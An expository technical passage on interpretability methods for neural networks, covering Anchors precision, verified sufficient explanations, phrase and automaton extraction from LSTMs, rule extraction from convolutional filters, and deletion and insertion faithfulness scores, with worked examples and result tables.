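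The same rule can have a different precision depending on how words are replaced. Suppose a network labels "not bad" as positive, and does the same for "not" followed by any other negative word. If "bad" is replaced with the unknown-word token half the time, {not} has a precision of 1/2, because the label holds only when "bad" is kept. If similar words replace "bad" instead and half of them are negative, the precision rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. With only negative substitutes it would reach 1, and {not} alone would be enough as an anchor. A short anchor may therefore mean that the remaining words don't matter, or only that their substitutes meant much the same.

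The placeholder avoids this, but the measured precision then depends partly on how the network happens to respond to a row of unknown words.

### A word that disappears because it recurs

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what the default code does in simple cases. To make $n$ copies of a text, the code draws a number for each free word from a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and a probability of 1/2, then replaces the word in that many randomly chosen copies. They prove that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each free word in each copy to decide whether to replace it.

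Each occurrence of a word is kept or removed by a separate coin flip, whereas LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together. This matters when a word recurs. Suppose a model returns "positive" if a review contains both "good" and "food", and one review contains "good" five times and "food" once.

| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| Empty | 31/32 × 1/2 = 0.484 |
| {good}, one occurrence | 1/2 = 0.5 |
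| {food} | 31/32 = 0.969 |
| {good, food} | 1 |

At least one of the five occurrences of "good" remains in 31 copies out of 32. The rule {food} alone therefore exceeds the precision threshold of 0.95, and the search leaves "good" out, although the model can't return "positive" without it. With four occurrences, {food} would have a precision of 15/16, or 0.938, and the anchor would include "good" again. In general, a word that the prediction depends on can be left out if it occurs more than $\lfloor\log_2(1/(1-\tau))\rfloor$ times, which is 4 for $\tau=0.95$. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this by running the default code 100 times on a text in which they increased the occurrences of "very" from four to five.

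The rule {food} has a precision of 0.969 on perturbed copies of this review, but a person who reads it as a general rule can mispredict the model's output. For example, "The food was cold" satisfies the rule, and the model returns "negative".

### Which words come first

Their other results concern models that represent a text by TF-IDF, a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The entry for word $j$ is $m_jv_j$, where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text and $v_j$ is its inverse document frequency:

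$$v_j=\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $N_j$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words have a high $v_j$. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in a single review has $v_j=7.2$, and a word found in 500 has $v_j=1.7$.

A linear classifier returns "positive" if $\lambda_0+\sum_j\lambda_jv_jm_j$ is above zero, where the $\lambda_j$ are its trained coefficients. If the rule fixes $a_j$ occurrences of word $j$, coin flips decide the remaining $m_j-a_j$. In a long text, the score of a random copy roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives

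$$\mathrm{prec}(A)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0+\frac12\sum_j\lambda_jv_j(m_j+a_j)}{\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)}}\right)$$

The numerator is the average score of the copies, the denominator is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing one more occurrence of word $j$ raises the average by $\frac12\lambda_jv_j$. The best rule therefore includes words in decreasing order of $\lambda_jv_j$ until its precision reaches the threshold. With coefficients of 1 for the rare word above and 3 for the common one, the products are 7.2 and 5.1, so the rare word comes first.

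That ranking ignores how often a word occurs. A word's total contribution to the score is $\lambda_jv_jm_j$, and most attribution methods would rank words by that total. So a moderately positive word that occurs six times may contribute the most to the score but still come late in the anchor.

Lopardo and colleagues then ran the default code on trained models and compared each anchor with an equally long list of the words with the highest $\lambda_jv_j$. For neural networks, they used the gradient with respect to each entry in place of $\lambda_j$. The table shows the average Jaccard index, where 1 means the two lists are identical.

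| Model and predictions | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic, confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The theory fits uncertain predictions fairly well and confident ones poorly. When a model is confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the code picks one more or less at random. A user who runs it again may get different words. In one test, the word "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors for a logistic model that gave it a coefficient of exactly zero. The approximate search caused this, since an exhaustive search with exact precisions would never include such a word.

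None of these networks was recurrent, and TF-IDF discards word order. TF-IDF also makes the placeholder harmless, because "UNK" isn't in the vocabulary and so has no entry in the vector. The coin flips and the effect of recurring words follow from the sampling, so they also apply to an LSTM, but the ranking by $\lambda_jv_j$ may not. In a small test on 50 restaurant reviews where BERT generated the replacement words, the anchors still matched the predicted ranking (0.83), but they were longer and took ten times as long to compute.

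### Long, empty and conflicting anchors

An anchor can be too long to help. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model placed in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his data reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes, including his country and occupation. Hardly anyone else satisfies such a rule. It does show that the case lies near the decision boundary, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's linear weights may give more insight here.

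Anchors can also be empty. Seldon describes this as typical of very imbalanced datasets. If a model returns "no fraud" for 99% of inputs, almost any perturbed copy gets that label. Redundant evidence has the same effect. Suppose a review contains five enthusiastic words and any one of them is enough for "positive". At least one of them remains in 31 of 32 perturbed copies, so the empty rule already has a precision of 0.969, and the explanation contains none of the five words.

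Two anchors may also contradict each other. The anchor {not, bad} predicts "positive" and {not, good} predicts "negative". The sentence "The plot is not good but the acting is not bad" satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, because each anchor has high precision and their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap. When one occurs, they suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. A higher threshold may not help in this example, because both rules could have a precision of 1 on perturbed copies of the sentences they came from. Neither set of copies contains a sentence with both phrases.

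### Trees and rewriting rules

If-then rules can also come from a local decision tree. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues proposed in 2018, fits such a tree as a surrogate model near the input. Lopardo and colleagues describe the explanation as the list of conditions that the input satisfies within the tree. For the model that needs "not" and "bad", a tree might first test for "bad" and then for "not". "This movie is not bad" contains both words, so the rule is the same as the anchor.

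Unlike the anchor, the other branches of the tree show, for instance, that the label becomes "negative" if "bad" stays and "not" is removed. A tree can also include conditions about absent words, which standard anchors can't express, though an extension that Delaunay and colleagues proposed in 2020 can. But the conditions describe the tree, so its rule may fail on the network if the tree imitates the network badly, whereas the search for anchors measures precision on the network directly.

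Semantically equivalent adversarial rules rewrite a text without changing its meaning, for example by turning "What is" into "What's", and are of interest when they change the network's answer on many inputs. An anchor instead identifies words that are enough to keep a prediction the same. The search for anchors replaces single words and never contracts a phrase, so it could assign a precision of 1 to an anchor even if a contraction that preserves the meaning would change the label. For adversarial rules, someone has to confirm that the new wording means the same as the original.

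### Reusing earlier rules

Finding anchors for large models takes a lot of computation, because each sample requires another run of the model. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) saves time by starting from a rule saved during an earlier search instead of the empty rule. It stores an unfinished rule from each search, with a precision of about 0.8, together with its input. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input. If the two are close enough, it replaces each part of the stored rule with the most similar part of the new input, such as "best" with "nice". The usual search then adds parts until the precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is close enough, it runs the full search and stores the result.

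| Model | Task | Anchors, time per input | MAnchors, time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Sentiment | 513 s | 59 s |
| Random forest | Sentiment | 32 s | 19 s |
| YOLOv8 | Photographs | 61 s | 32 s |

The gain is largest for the language model, where the program needed 87% fewer samples. But the rules it finds are slightly worse. On Llama, the average anchor grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored rules that don't quite suit the new input.

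They also used an error probability of $\delta=0.6$, which they describe as the default, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. A rule then has to reach the threshold with only 40% confidence. The comparison between the two methods may still be fair, but an anchor with the original guarantee would take longer to find than either column shows.

### Proof instead of samples

However many samples an anchor passes, some untested input may break it. Tools for neural network verification can exclude this within limits, by proving that no input in a given range changes the label. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set $S$ of input parts sufficient if

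$$\arg\max_j f_j(x_S;\tilde{x}_{\bar S})=\arg\max_j f_j(x)\quad\text{for all }\tilde{x}\text{ with }\|\tilde{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The parts in $S$ keep their original values, and all the others may vary within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The condition allows no exceptions, whereas an anchor may fail for 5% of the copies.

A small example from the paper shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. A network receives the values (0, 1, 1) and gives its two classes scores of 15 and 46. All the network's weights are positive, so we can find the range of each score by working through the lowest and highest input values layer by layer. If the second and third values stay fixed and the first can be anything from 0 to 1, the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the second and third values are sufficient for the prediction.

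The standard procedure for finding a small sufficient set starts with all the parts and tries to release them one at a time. A part stays released if the verifier proves that the rest are still sufficient. The result is minimal in the sense that every part of it is needed, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. Suppose a label holds if $C$ is present or if both $A$ and $B$ are. A search that tries to release $C$ first will end with $\{A,B\}$, although $\{C\}$ would have been enough.

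Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general networks, and theorists believe the class $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder than NP. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies a simpler design whose output is a sum of separate functions of each input value. One can then work out separately how far each value could lower the score, and release the least harmful ones first. Convolutional and recurrent networks don't have this structure.

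Even the one-at-a-time procedure needs a query for every part, and each query is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose outputs are ranges instead of single numbers. A set that is sufficient for the small network is provably sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program enlarges the network slightly and tries again. They also report that sets from heuristic methods were usually not sufficient. An anchor can fail this test and still have the right precision, because a verifier looks for the single worst input, which random samples will almost never hit.

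*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out that consecutive queries differ only in which parts are fixed, so a verifier can reuse earlier work. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, exploit the same overlap. They also change what happens when the verifier runs out of time. The standard procedure keeps the undecided pixel in the explanation and fixes it from then on. Theirs marks the pixel as unknown and continues to vary it, which makes it easier to find an input that changes the label. The explanation then separates pixels for which the verifier found such an input from those it couldn't decide. These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one:

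| Network and images | Procedure | Time per image | Pixels in the explanation | Pixels with a label change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, handwritten digits | Standard | 45 minutes | 248 | 0 |
| 3 layers, handwritten digits | New | 10 minutes | 255 | 160 |
| 7 layers, handwritten digits | Standard | 4 hours | 452 | 0 |
| 7 layers, handwritten digits | New | 74 minutes | 457 | 207 |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 photographs | Standard | 7.1 hours | 731 | 0 |
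| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 photographs | New | 1.8 hours | 733 | 467 |

According to De Palma and colleagues, provably minimal explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units or for inputs with many values. The larger network here has about 230,000 such units, so finding label changes for hundreds of pixels is progress. But the images are tiny, and the networks were specially trained to be easier to verify. The explanations are also long. A rule that fixes 457 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit is hard to read as a reason, which is why De Palma and colleagues direct attention to the 207 pixels in the last column.

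The guarantee also covers only small changes to the pixels outside the set. In the tests on digits, each of these pixels could change by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel could turn dark grey but not white. The proof shows that such changes can't alter the label, but not that the network could do without those pixels. An anchor tests that by laying another picture over them.

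## Can rules describe a whole network?

An anchor explains one prediction. Even a set of well-chosen anchors may leave most inputs uncovered, so other methods try to describe the whole network at once. They fit a surrogate model that people can read, such as a ranked list of phrases or a decision tree, to imitate the network on every input. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network, while its accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct label.

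### One term per word

To extract phrases such as "worst customer service ever" from LSTMs, Murdoch and Szlam needed a score for each word in each document, which they derived from the cell update $c_t=f_tc_{t-1}+i_t\tilde c_t$. Applying the update twice expresses the final memory in terms of the memory two words earlier:

$$c_T=f_Tf_{T-1}c_{T-2}+f_Ti_{T-1}\tilde c_{T-1}+i_T\tilde c_T$$

Repeating this back to the first word, where $c_0=0$, leaves one term per word:

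$$c_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t,\qquad e_t=(f_T\cdots f_{t+1})\,i_t\,\tilde c_t$$

Each term is the value its word added to the memory, multiplied by every later forget gate. In the running example, a word changed a memory entry from 0.6 to −0.6 by reducing the old value to 0.3 and adding −0.9. Suppose one more word follows, with a forget gate of 0.8, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate value of 0.4. The entry becomes 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.28. The earliest words contribute 0.24 to this total, the word that reversed the sign contributes −0.72, and the last word contributes 0.2.

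The class score depends on $\tanh(c_T)$, so the terms still have to pass through the tanh. Murdoch and Szlam add them in reading order and credit each word with the change it causes. With $s_t=e_1+\dots+e_t$, the score of word $t$ for class $k$ is

$$\gamma_{k,t}=\exp\Big(W_k\big(o_T\odot[\tanh(s_t)-\tanh(s_{t-1})]\big)\Big)$$

where $W_k$ holds the class weights and $o_T$ is the last output gate. The changes add up to $\tanh(c_T)$, so the word scores multiply to $\exp(W_kh_T)$, the quantity that the softmax turns into the probability of class $k$. A score of 1 means no effect. If the memory had only this one entry, with an output gate and class weight of 1, the three scores would be 1.27, 0.51 and 1.19, and their product would be 0.76.

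The split is exact, but it treats the gate values as fixed. If "not" changes the gates at the next word, the effect is counted in other words' terms. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch later helped develop, handles such interactions more carefully.

### Returning the first phrase that matches

A phrase is useful for a rule if it favours the same class wherever it occurs. Murdoch and Szlam first collected runs of up to five neighbouring words that all scored above 1.1 for some class. They then multiplied the word scores within each phrase, averaged the products over all its occurrences and compared the two classes:

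$$S=\frac{\text{average of }\prod\gamma_{\text{negative}}}{\text{average of }\prod\gamma_{\text{positive}}}$$

If "not worth the money" averaged 4 for the negative class and 0.5 for the positive one, its score would be 4 divided by 0.5, or 8, in favour of "negative". For a phrase that favours "positive", the score is the positive average divided by the negative one. The classifier tries the phrases in order of score and uses only the first match.

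They also adapted the method to WikiMovies, which has over 100,000 questions about films with matching Wikipedia articles. The LSTM reads an article together with the question and estimates whether each name in the article is the answer. Here the phrases contain a placeholder for the name. For questions about a film's writer, one of the top patterns was "film adapted from" followed by any name.

This table gives the accuracy of the LSTMs and the phrase lists. Murdoch and Szlam tried two word scores designed for LSTMs, the one above and a simpler one that ignores later forget gates, and the table includes the better result. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

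| Dataset | LSTM | Best phrase list | Phrases from gradient scores | Possible fidelity of the best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.3% | 86.5% | 65.0% | 82–91% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 87.3% | 77.4% | 68.0% | 65–90% |
| WikiMovies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 57.4% | 54–94% |

The other LSTM-specific score gave 81.2%, 76.2% and 69.4%. On WikiMovies, the better score was the one that includes the later forget gates.

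Murdoch and Szlam write that the phrases approximate the WikiMovies LSTM "with less than 6% error". That figure is the difference between two accuracies, and it doesn't measure how often the phrases and the LSTM agree. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the phrase list on 13.5%. The two disagree on 18.2% of reviews if their mistakes never overlap, and on 8.8% if the phrase list repeats every LSTM mistake, so their rate of agreement, or fidelity, is between about 82% and 91%. The range is much wider for the other datasets. A phrase list that describes the network should repeat its mistakes, but doing so doesn't make the list more accurate.

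Murdoch and Szlam also list film-review sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly and the phrase list didn't, so the list was certainly not faithful to the LSTM in these cases. One sentence begins "This is a great subject for a movie" and goes on to complain that Hollywood squandered the opportunity. The phrase list matched "is a great" and labelled it positive. It made the same mistake with "witty dialogue", which the film treated badly, and with a "happy ending" that the reviewer found implausible. It made the opposite mistake when it matched "mess" and gave a negative label to a film described as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess".

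In each case the rest of the sentence changes what the phrase implies, and the LSTM's output reflected that change. A longer list of phrases wouldn't help much, because the classifier never combines two phrases. Phrases summarize the strongest evidence in an LSTM fairly well, but they leave out much of what a recurrent network captures beyond a list of words.

### States instead of phrases

A finite automaton can represent the effect of earlier symbols on later ones. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the string. Like a recurrent network, it reads one symbol at a time and keeps a summary of the past, but that summary is one state from a short list rather than hundreds of numbers.

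Take the language of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Two states are enough:

| Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

For the string 1011, the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd. It therefore rejects the string, which contains three 1s.

Suppose a recurrent network has learned this language and stores a single value, which is always near 0.9 after an even number of 1s and near −0.8 after an odd number. The values form two clusters. Running the network on a 0 and on a 1 from a point in each cluster gives the transitions in the table above.

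Researchers have used this approach since the 1990s. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trace the use of k-means clustering to 1993 and describe a 1996 method by Omlin and Giles that cuts the range of every hidden value into equal intervals. The method worked on networks with 8 hidden values, but with 50 values and only two intervals each, there are $2^{50}$ regions, about a quadrillion.

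Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, trained an LSTM with eight memory cells to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, which psychologists had designed to study how people learn rules unconsciously. They then clustered the network's hidden values and linked two clusters whenever a symbol moved the network from one to the other. They also tried the method on sequences from electrical diagrams, whose grammar nobody knew in advance, so a human expert had to judge the result.

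The weakness of clustering is that someone must choose the number of clusters before extraction begins. With a single cluster in the example above, Even and Odd would merge and the automaton would be useless. Too many clusters are less harmful, since a standard procedure can merge states that behave identically, but the automaton for a large network may be too big to finish building.

### Learning from queries and counterexamples

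Weiss and colleagues avoid this choice with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a string on which the automaton fails.

For the even-number language, L* first queries the empty string, which is accepted. It then queries 0 (accepted) and 1 (rejected), so 1 must lead to a second state. Next it queries 10 (rejected) and 11 (accepted). These five answers determine the whole table, which L* proposes as its automaton.

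A trained network answers membership queries directly, because it labels any string it receives. Equivalence queries are the difficult part, since there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a second, rougher automaton:

1. They divide the network's hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of the rough automaton.
2. They step through the rough automaton and the one proposed by L* in parallel until the two conflict.
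3. They run the network on the strings involved in the conflict.
4. If the network contradicts the proposal, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its automaton. If the network contradicts the rough automaton, they split one region and start again.

The method thus divides regions further only where the network's behaviour requires it. For the same reason, every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network labels strings. But the two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network, so the method doesn't prove the result correct.

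Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s. It recovered the correct automaton from a GRU in under two seconds each time. They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages with larger alphabets and more states, and recovered the exact training language from 36 of them. On the GRUs trained on the most complex of these languages, the method of Omlin and Giles failed to finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. The new method returned automata within 30 seconds, most with 10 or 11 states, and these agreed with the networks on over 99% of test strings.

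Balanced brackets are harder, because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. With each counterexample, L* learned one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. The resulting automata agreed with the GRU and the LSTM on 99.98% of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues instead searched for counterexamples by random sampling, L* reached a depth of only two or three, and agreement was 87% for the GRU and 94% for the LSTM.

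The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search produced the counterexample "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. The extraction itself failed. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing on the training strings, and the next revision ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

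The problem is much worse for ordinary prose. The email language has 38 symbols, but a sentiment classifier may have a vocabulary of 30,000 words. An automaton with 100 states would then need three million transitions, and L* would have to query the network at least once for each. Sentiment is also a matter of degree, so even a crude classifier that only checks whether words of praise outnumber words of complaint has to track the difference between the two counts. In a 160-word review, that difference can take 321 values, and each needs its own state. A real LSTM gives every word a different weight, and every irregularity in its behaviour becomes another counterexample. The states also have no names, so someone would still have to work out what each one means.

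### Turning filters into true-or-false statements

For images, an if-then rule about single pixels would be unreadable, so researchers write rules about the filters in the last convolutional layer, which often respond to whole objects or parts of them. Unlike anchors, these methods need access to the network's internals.

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracts rules from VGG16 networks trained to tell apart three kinds of road scene. It reduces each of the 512 filters' maps to a single strength, the sum of the map's values. A filter counts as "true" for an image if its strength is above its average over the training images. If the average is 40, strengths of 41 and 90 both become "true" and 39 becomes "false". This step makes logical rules possible but discards much of the information that the later layers use.

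They then trained a decision tree to predict the network's label from these true-or-false values. Each path through the tree is a rule of at most six conditions. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, they obtained 25 rules that used 33 different conditions. The network classified 94.7% of the test images correctly and the rules 90.3%. For driveways, forest roads and streets, they obtained 33 rules, which did much worse than the network, classifying 69.6% of the images correctly compared with 90.9%.

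After the researchers named the filters, one rule was "crowd and no grass means street". This makes sense for a network that only has to distinguish streets from desert and forest roads, though nobody would use the rule in everyday life. The rule and the network both mislabelled a forest road with people and no grass as "street". The rule suggests a reason for the network's error, and the researchers could test this explanation by editing the image.

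*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaced the tree with an algorithm that learns general rules and their exceptions. A rule might state that an image shows a bathroom if it contains a bathtub and no bed, unless a listed exception applies. Exceptions save space because the general rule doesn't have to list every unusual case. *NeSyFOLD* also set the threshold differently, at 0.6 times the filter's average strength plus 0.7 times the standard deviation of that strength.

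The table compares the two methods on indoor scenes and German traffic signs. Each cell gives the fidelity, followed by the total number of conditions in all the rules.

| Classes | CNN accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, retrained CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 97% | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 |
| 3 scenes | 94% | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 |
| 5 scenes | 85% | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 |
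| 10 scenes | 70% | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 |

With two scenes, a few dozen conditions reproduce the network well. With ten, the rules and the network label more than half of the images differently, so the rules don't describe the network. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the thresholds, because more classes require more filters and thresholding each filter loses information. The network also classified the ten scenes poorly, so the researchers extracted those rules only from the images it was most confident about.

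NeSyFOLD's rule sets are clearly smaller than ERIC's. Its advantage in fidelity is less certain, because ERIC's code is proprietary and its figures come from earlier papers, which used separately trained networks.

For the last column, Padalkar and colleagues trained the network further with a penalty that leaves only a few strongly responding filters per class. The rules became much shorter and usually a little more faithful, but they describe the retrained network, not the original. The result for traffic signs varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

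### Where the names come from

Townsend and colleagues named filters by hand. For each filter, they looked at the ten training images that activated it most strongly and chose a word for what those images had in common. Some filters were easy to name, such as those for crowds, cars or cliffs. They settled on "grey" for another filter and made up the label "TreesMisc" for one whose images showed cars, a lake and some planks among trees.

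Padalkar and colleagues automated this step using photographs in which people had outlined and labelled every object. For the ten images that activate a filter most, their program measures what share of the highlighted area belongs to each object. It then names the filter after every object that scores within a chosen margin of the top score, so scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers give the name "cabinets, door". This measure probably favours large objects. If the map for a lamp spills over onto the wall behind it, "wall" may get the higher score.

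They checked the names on test images, counting a name as correct if at least one of its objects was visible in the highlighted area. Wider margins gave better results, but a name that lists more objects is also more likely to include a visible one by chance.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, dealt with the problem earlier by changing the network. They trained it with an extra loss that pushes each filter in the top layer to respond to one part of the image, such as an animal's head. They then labelled the filters by hand or assigned each to the nearest body part that people had marked in the images.

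Naming units is much simpler when a network has only a few clearly separated ones. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains logical rules together with a small convolutional network whose three output units stand for X, O and a blank cell on a three-by-three board. Checking which symbols activate each unit is enough to name it.

Measuring fidelity doesn't show whether the filters are named correctly. If someone swapped "crowd" and "grass" throughout ERIC's rules, the program would return the same labels, because it only uses the filters' values. A rule set can therefore imitate the network perfectly and still mislead people about what the network responds to.

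In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) use perturbation to name statements about hidden neurons in text models. If masking a keyword turns a statement from true to false, they link the statement to that keyword. This tests the link more directly than looking for what the top examples have in common, but it again depends on how the network responds to a masked word. They apply the method to a transformer that labels tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad.

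### How much fidelity a short description costs

Zhang and colleagues' trees show the trade-off between size and fidelity most clearly. Each node is a weighted sum of filter activations, not a true-or-false rule, and approximates the class score for a group of images. The procedure starts with one leaf per image, whose weights come from the gradient of that image's class score. It then repeatedly merges the groups that can be combined with the least loss, so nodes nearer the top describe more images.

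These are their averages for VGG-16 networks trained on 30 kinds of animal. The fit measures how closely the filters' contributions in the tree match those in the network, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Layer of the tree | Number of nodes | Fit | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 50th | 237 | 0.52 | 88.6% |
| 100th | 402 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
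| Leaves | One per image | 1.00 | 87.8% |

Five nodes are easy to read but poorly match how the network uses its filters. The leaves match it perfectly, but only because each one explains a single image, so they summarise nothing. Accuracy falls as fit improves, which again shows that accuracy can't be used to measure fidelity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the tree's design, which looks for patterns within one kind of animal and ignores all other images.

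Townsend and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their decision trees, where deeper trees gave higher fidelity but longer programs. They also tried to describe several layers at once, using rules that derive each filter's value from the filters in the previous layer. Accuracy fell with every added layer, and the program grew exponentially.

However, a larger rule set isn't always a more faithful one. Geng and colleagues compared four extraction methods on small benchmarks with numerical inputs. These are the results for one of them, called MAGIC:

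| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 85.4% | 58 |
| ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 392 |
| CGXPLAIN | 91.5% | 7 |
| NeuroLogic | 90.8% | 6 |

The two shortest rule sets were also the most faithful, so many of ECLAIRE's 392 rules were probably unnecessary. NeuroLogic may need so few rules partly because of how it sets thresholds. ERIC uses a filter's average strength, whatever the class, while NeuroLogic searches for the value that best separates one class from all the others. Rule sets can also be too short, as on another benchmark, where C5.0 returned a single rule with a fidelity of 53%. All these networks were small, and the results may not carry over to image classifiers with hundreds of filters per layer.

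Recent work on convolutional networks mostly tries to lose less information when turning filters into true-or-false statements. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups filters that produce similar maps, so that one statement can stand for several filters. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, train the network so that its filters are almost fully on or off before they are converted. They report rule sets that are 53% smaller and 9% more accurate than those of earlier methods, with accuracy within 3% of the original network's. The last two figures again measure accuracy, and the method again requires special training.

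The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes convolutional networks as better suited to rule extraction than transformers, because single filters naturally detect local visual concepts. It also warns that rule sets become much harder to understand as the number of statements grows.

When a model is built to use rules from the start, the rules produce its output, so they are faithful to it by design. But shortening them can still change the predictions. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) describes such a model, which predicts the next event in a sequence. Simplifying the model's rules raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

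## How can one tell whether an image explanation is faithful?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a faithful explanation as one that reflects what the network does rather than what a person would do with the same input. A heat map that looks sensible may fail this requirement, and nobody has a correct map for a deep network to compare it with. Researchers have therefore tried to check faithfulness indirectly by removing pixels in order of importance, retraining networks on the remaining pixels, planting evidence whose role they know, and comparing methods with one another and with experts.

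### Two curves

Picard and colleagues describe the deletion and insertion scores as the most popular tests of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both together with RISE. For the deletion score, a program ranks the regions of an image by their attribution and replaces them one after another, starting with the most important. For the insertion score, it starts with an image that contains only the replacement and restores the original regions in the same order. It runs the network after every step. If $u_{1:i}$ stands for the $i$ most important of $d$ regions, the scores are

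$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}f\big(x\text{ with }u_{1:i}\text{ replaced}\big)$$

$$\text{Insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}f\big(x\text{ with all but }u_{1:i}\text{ replaced}\big)$$

Each score is the area under a curve of the class score. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. In this invented example, a map ranks a bird's head first, then its body, its tail and the sky:

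| Step | Visible in deletion | Probability | Visible in insertion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 0.9 | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | Body, tail, sky | 0.6 | Head | 0.5 |
| 2 | Tail, sky | 0.2 | Head, body | 0.7 |
| 3 | Sky | 0 | Head, body, tail | 0.9 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | Everything | 0.9 |

The deletion score is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2, and the insertion score is 0.75. If the map had ranked the sky first, the probability would have stayed at 0.9 after the first deletion, and the deletion score would have been 0.425. The steps are smaller on real photographs. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with heavily blurred content, which makes about 56 steps.

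An insertion or deletion score means little without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, reports insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for two methods that build heat maps from a network's convolutional layers. Restoring the pixels in random order gave 0.902, so the maps accounted for only a small part of those scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that the scores also don't measure whether a map distinguishes between similar classes, such as two species of finch.

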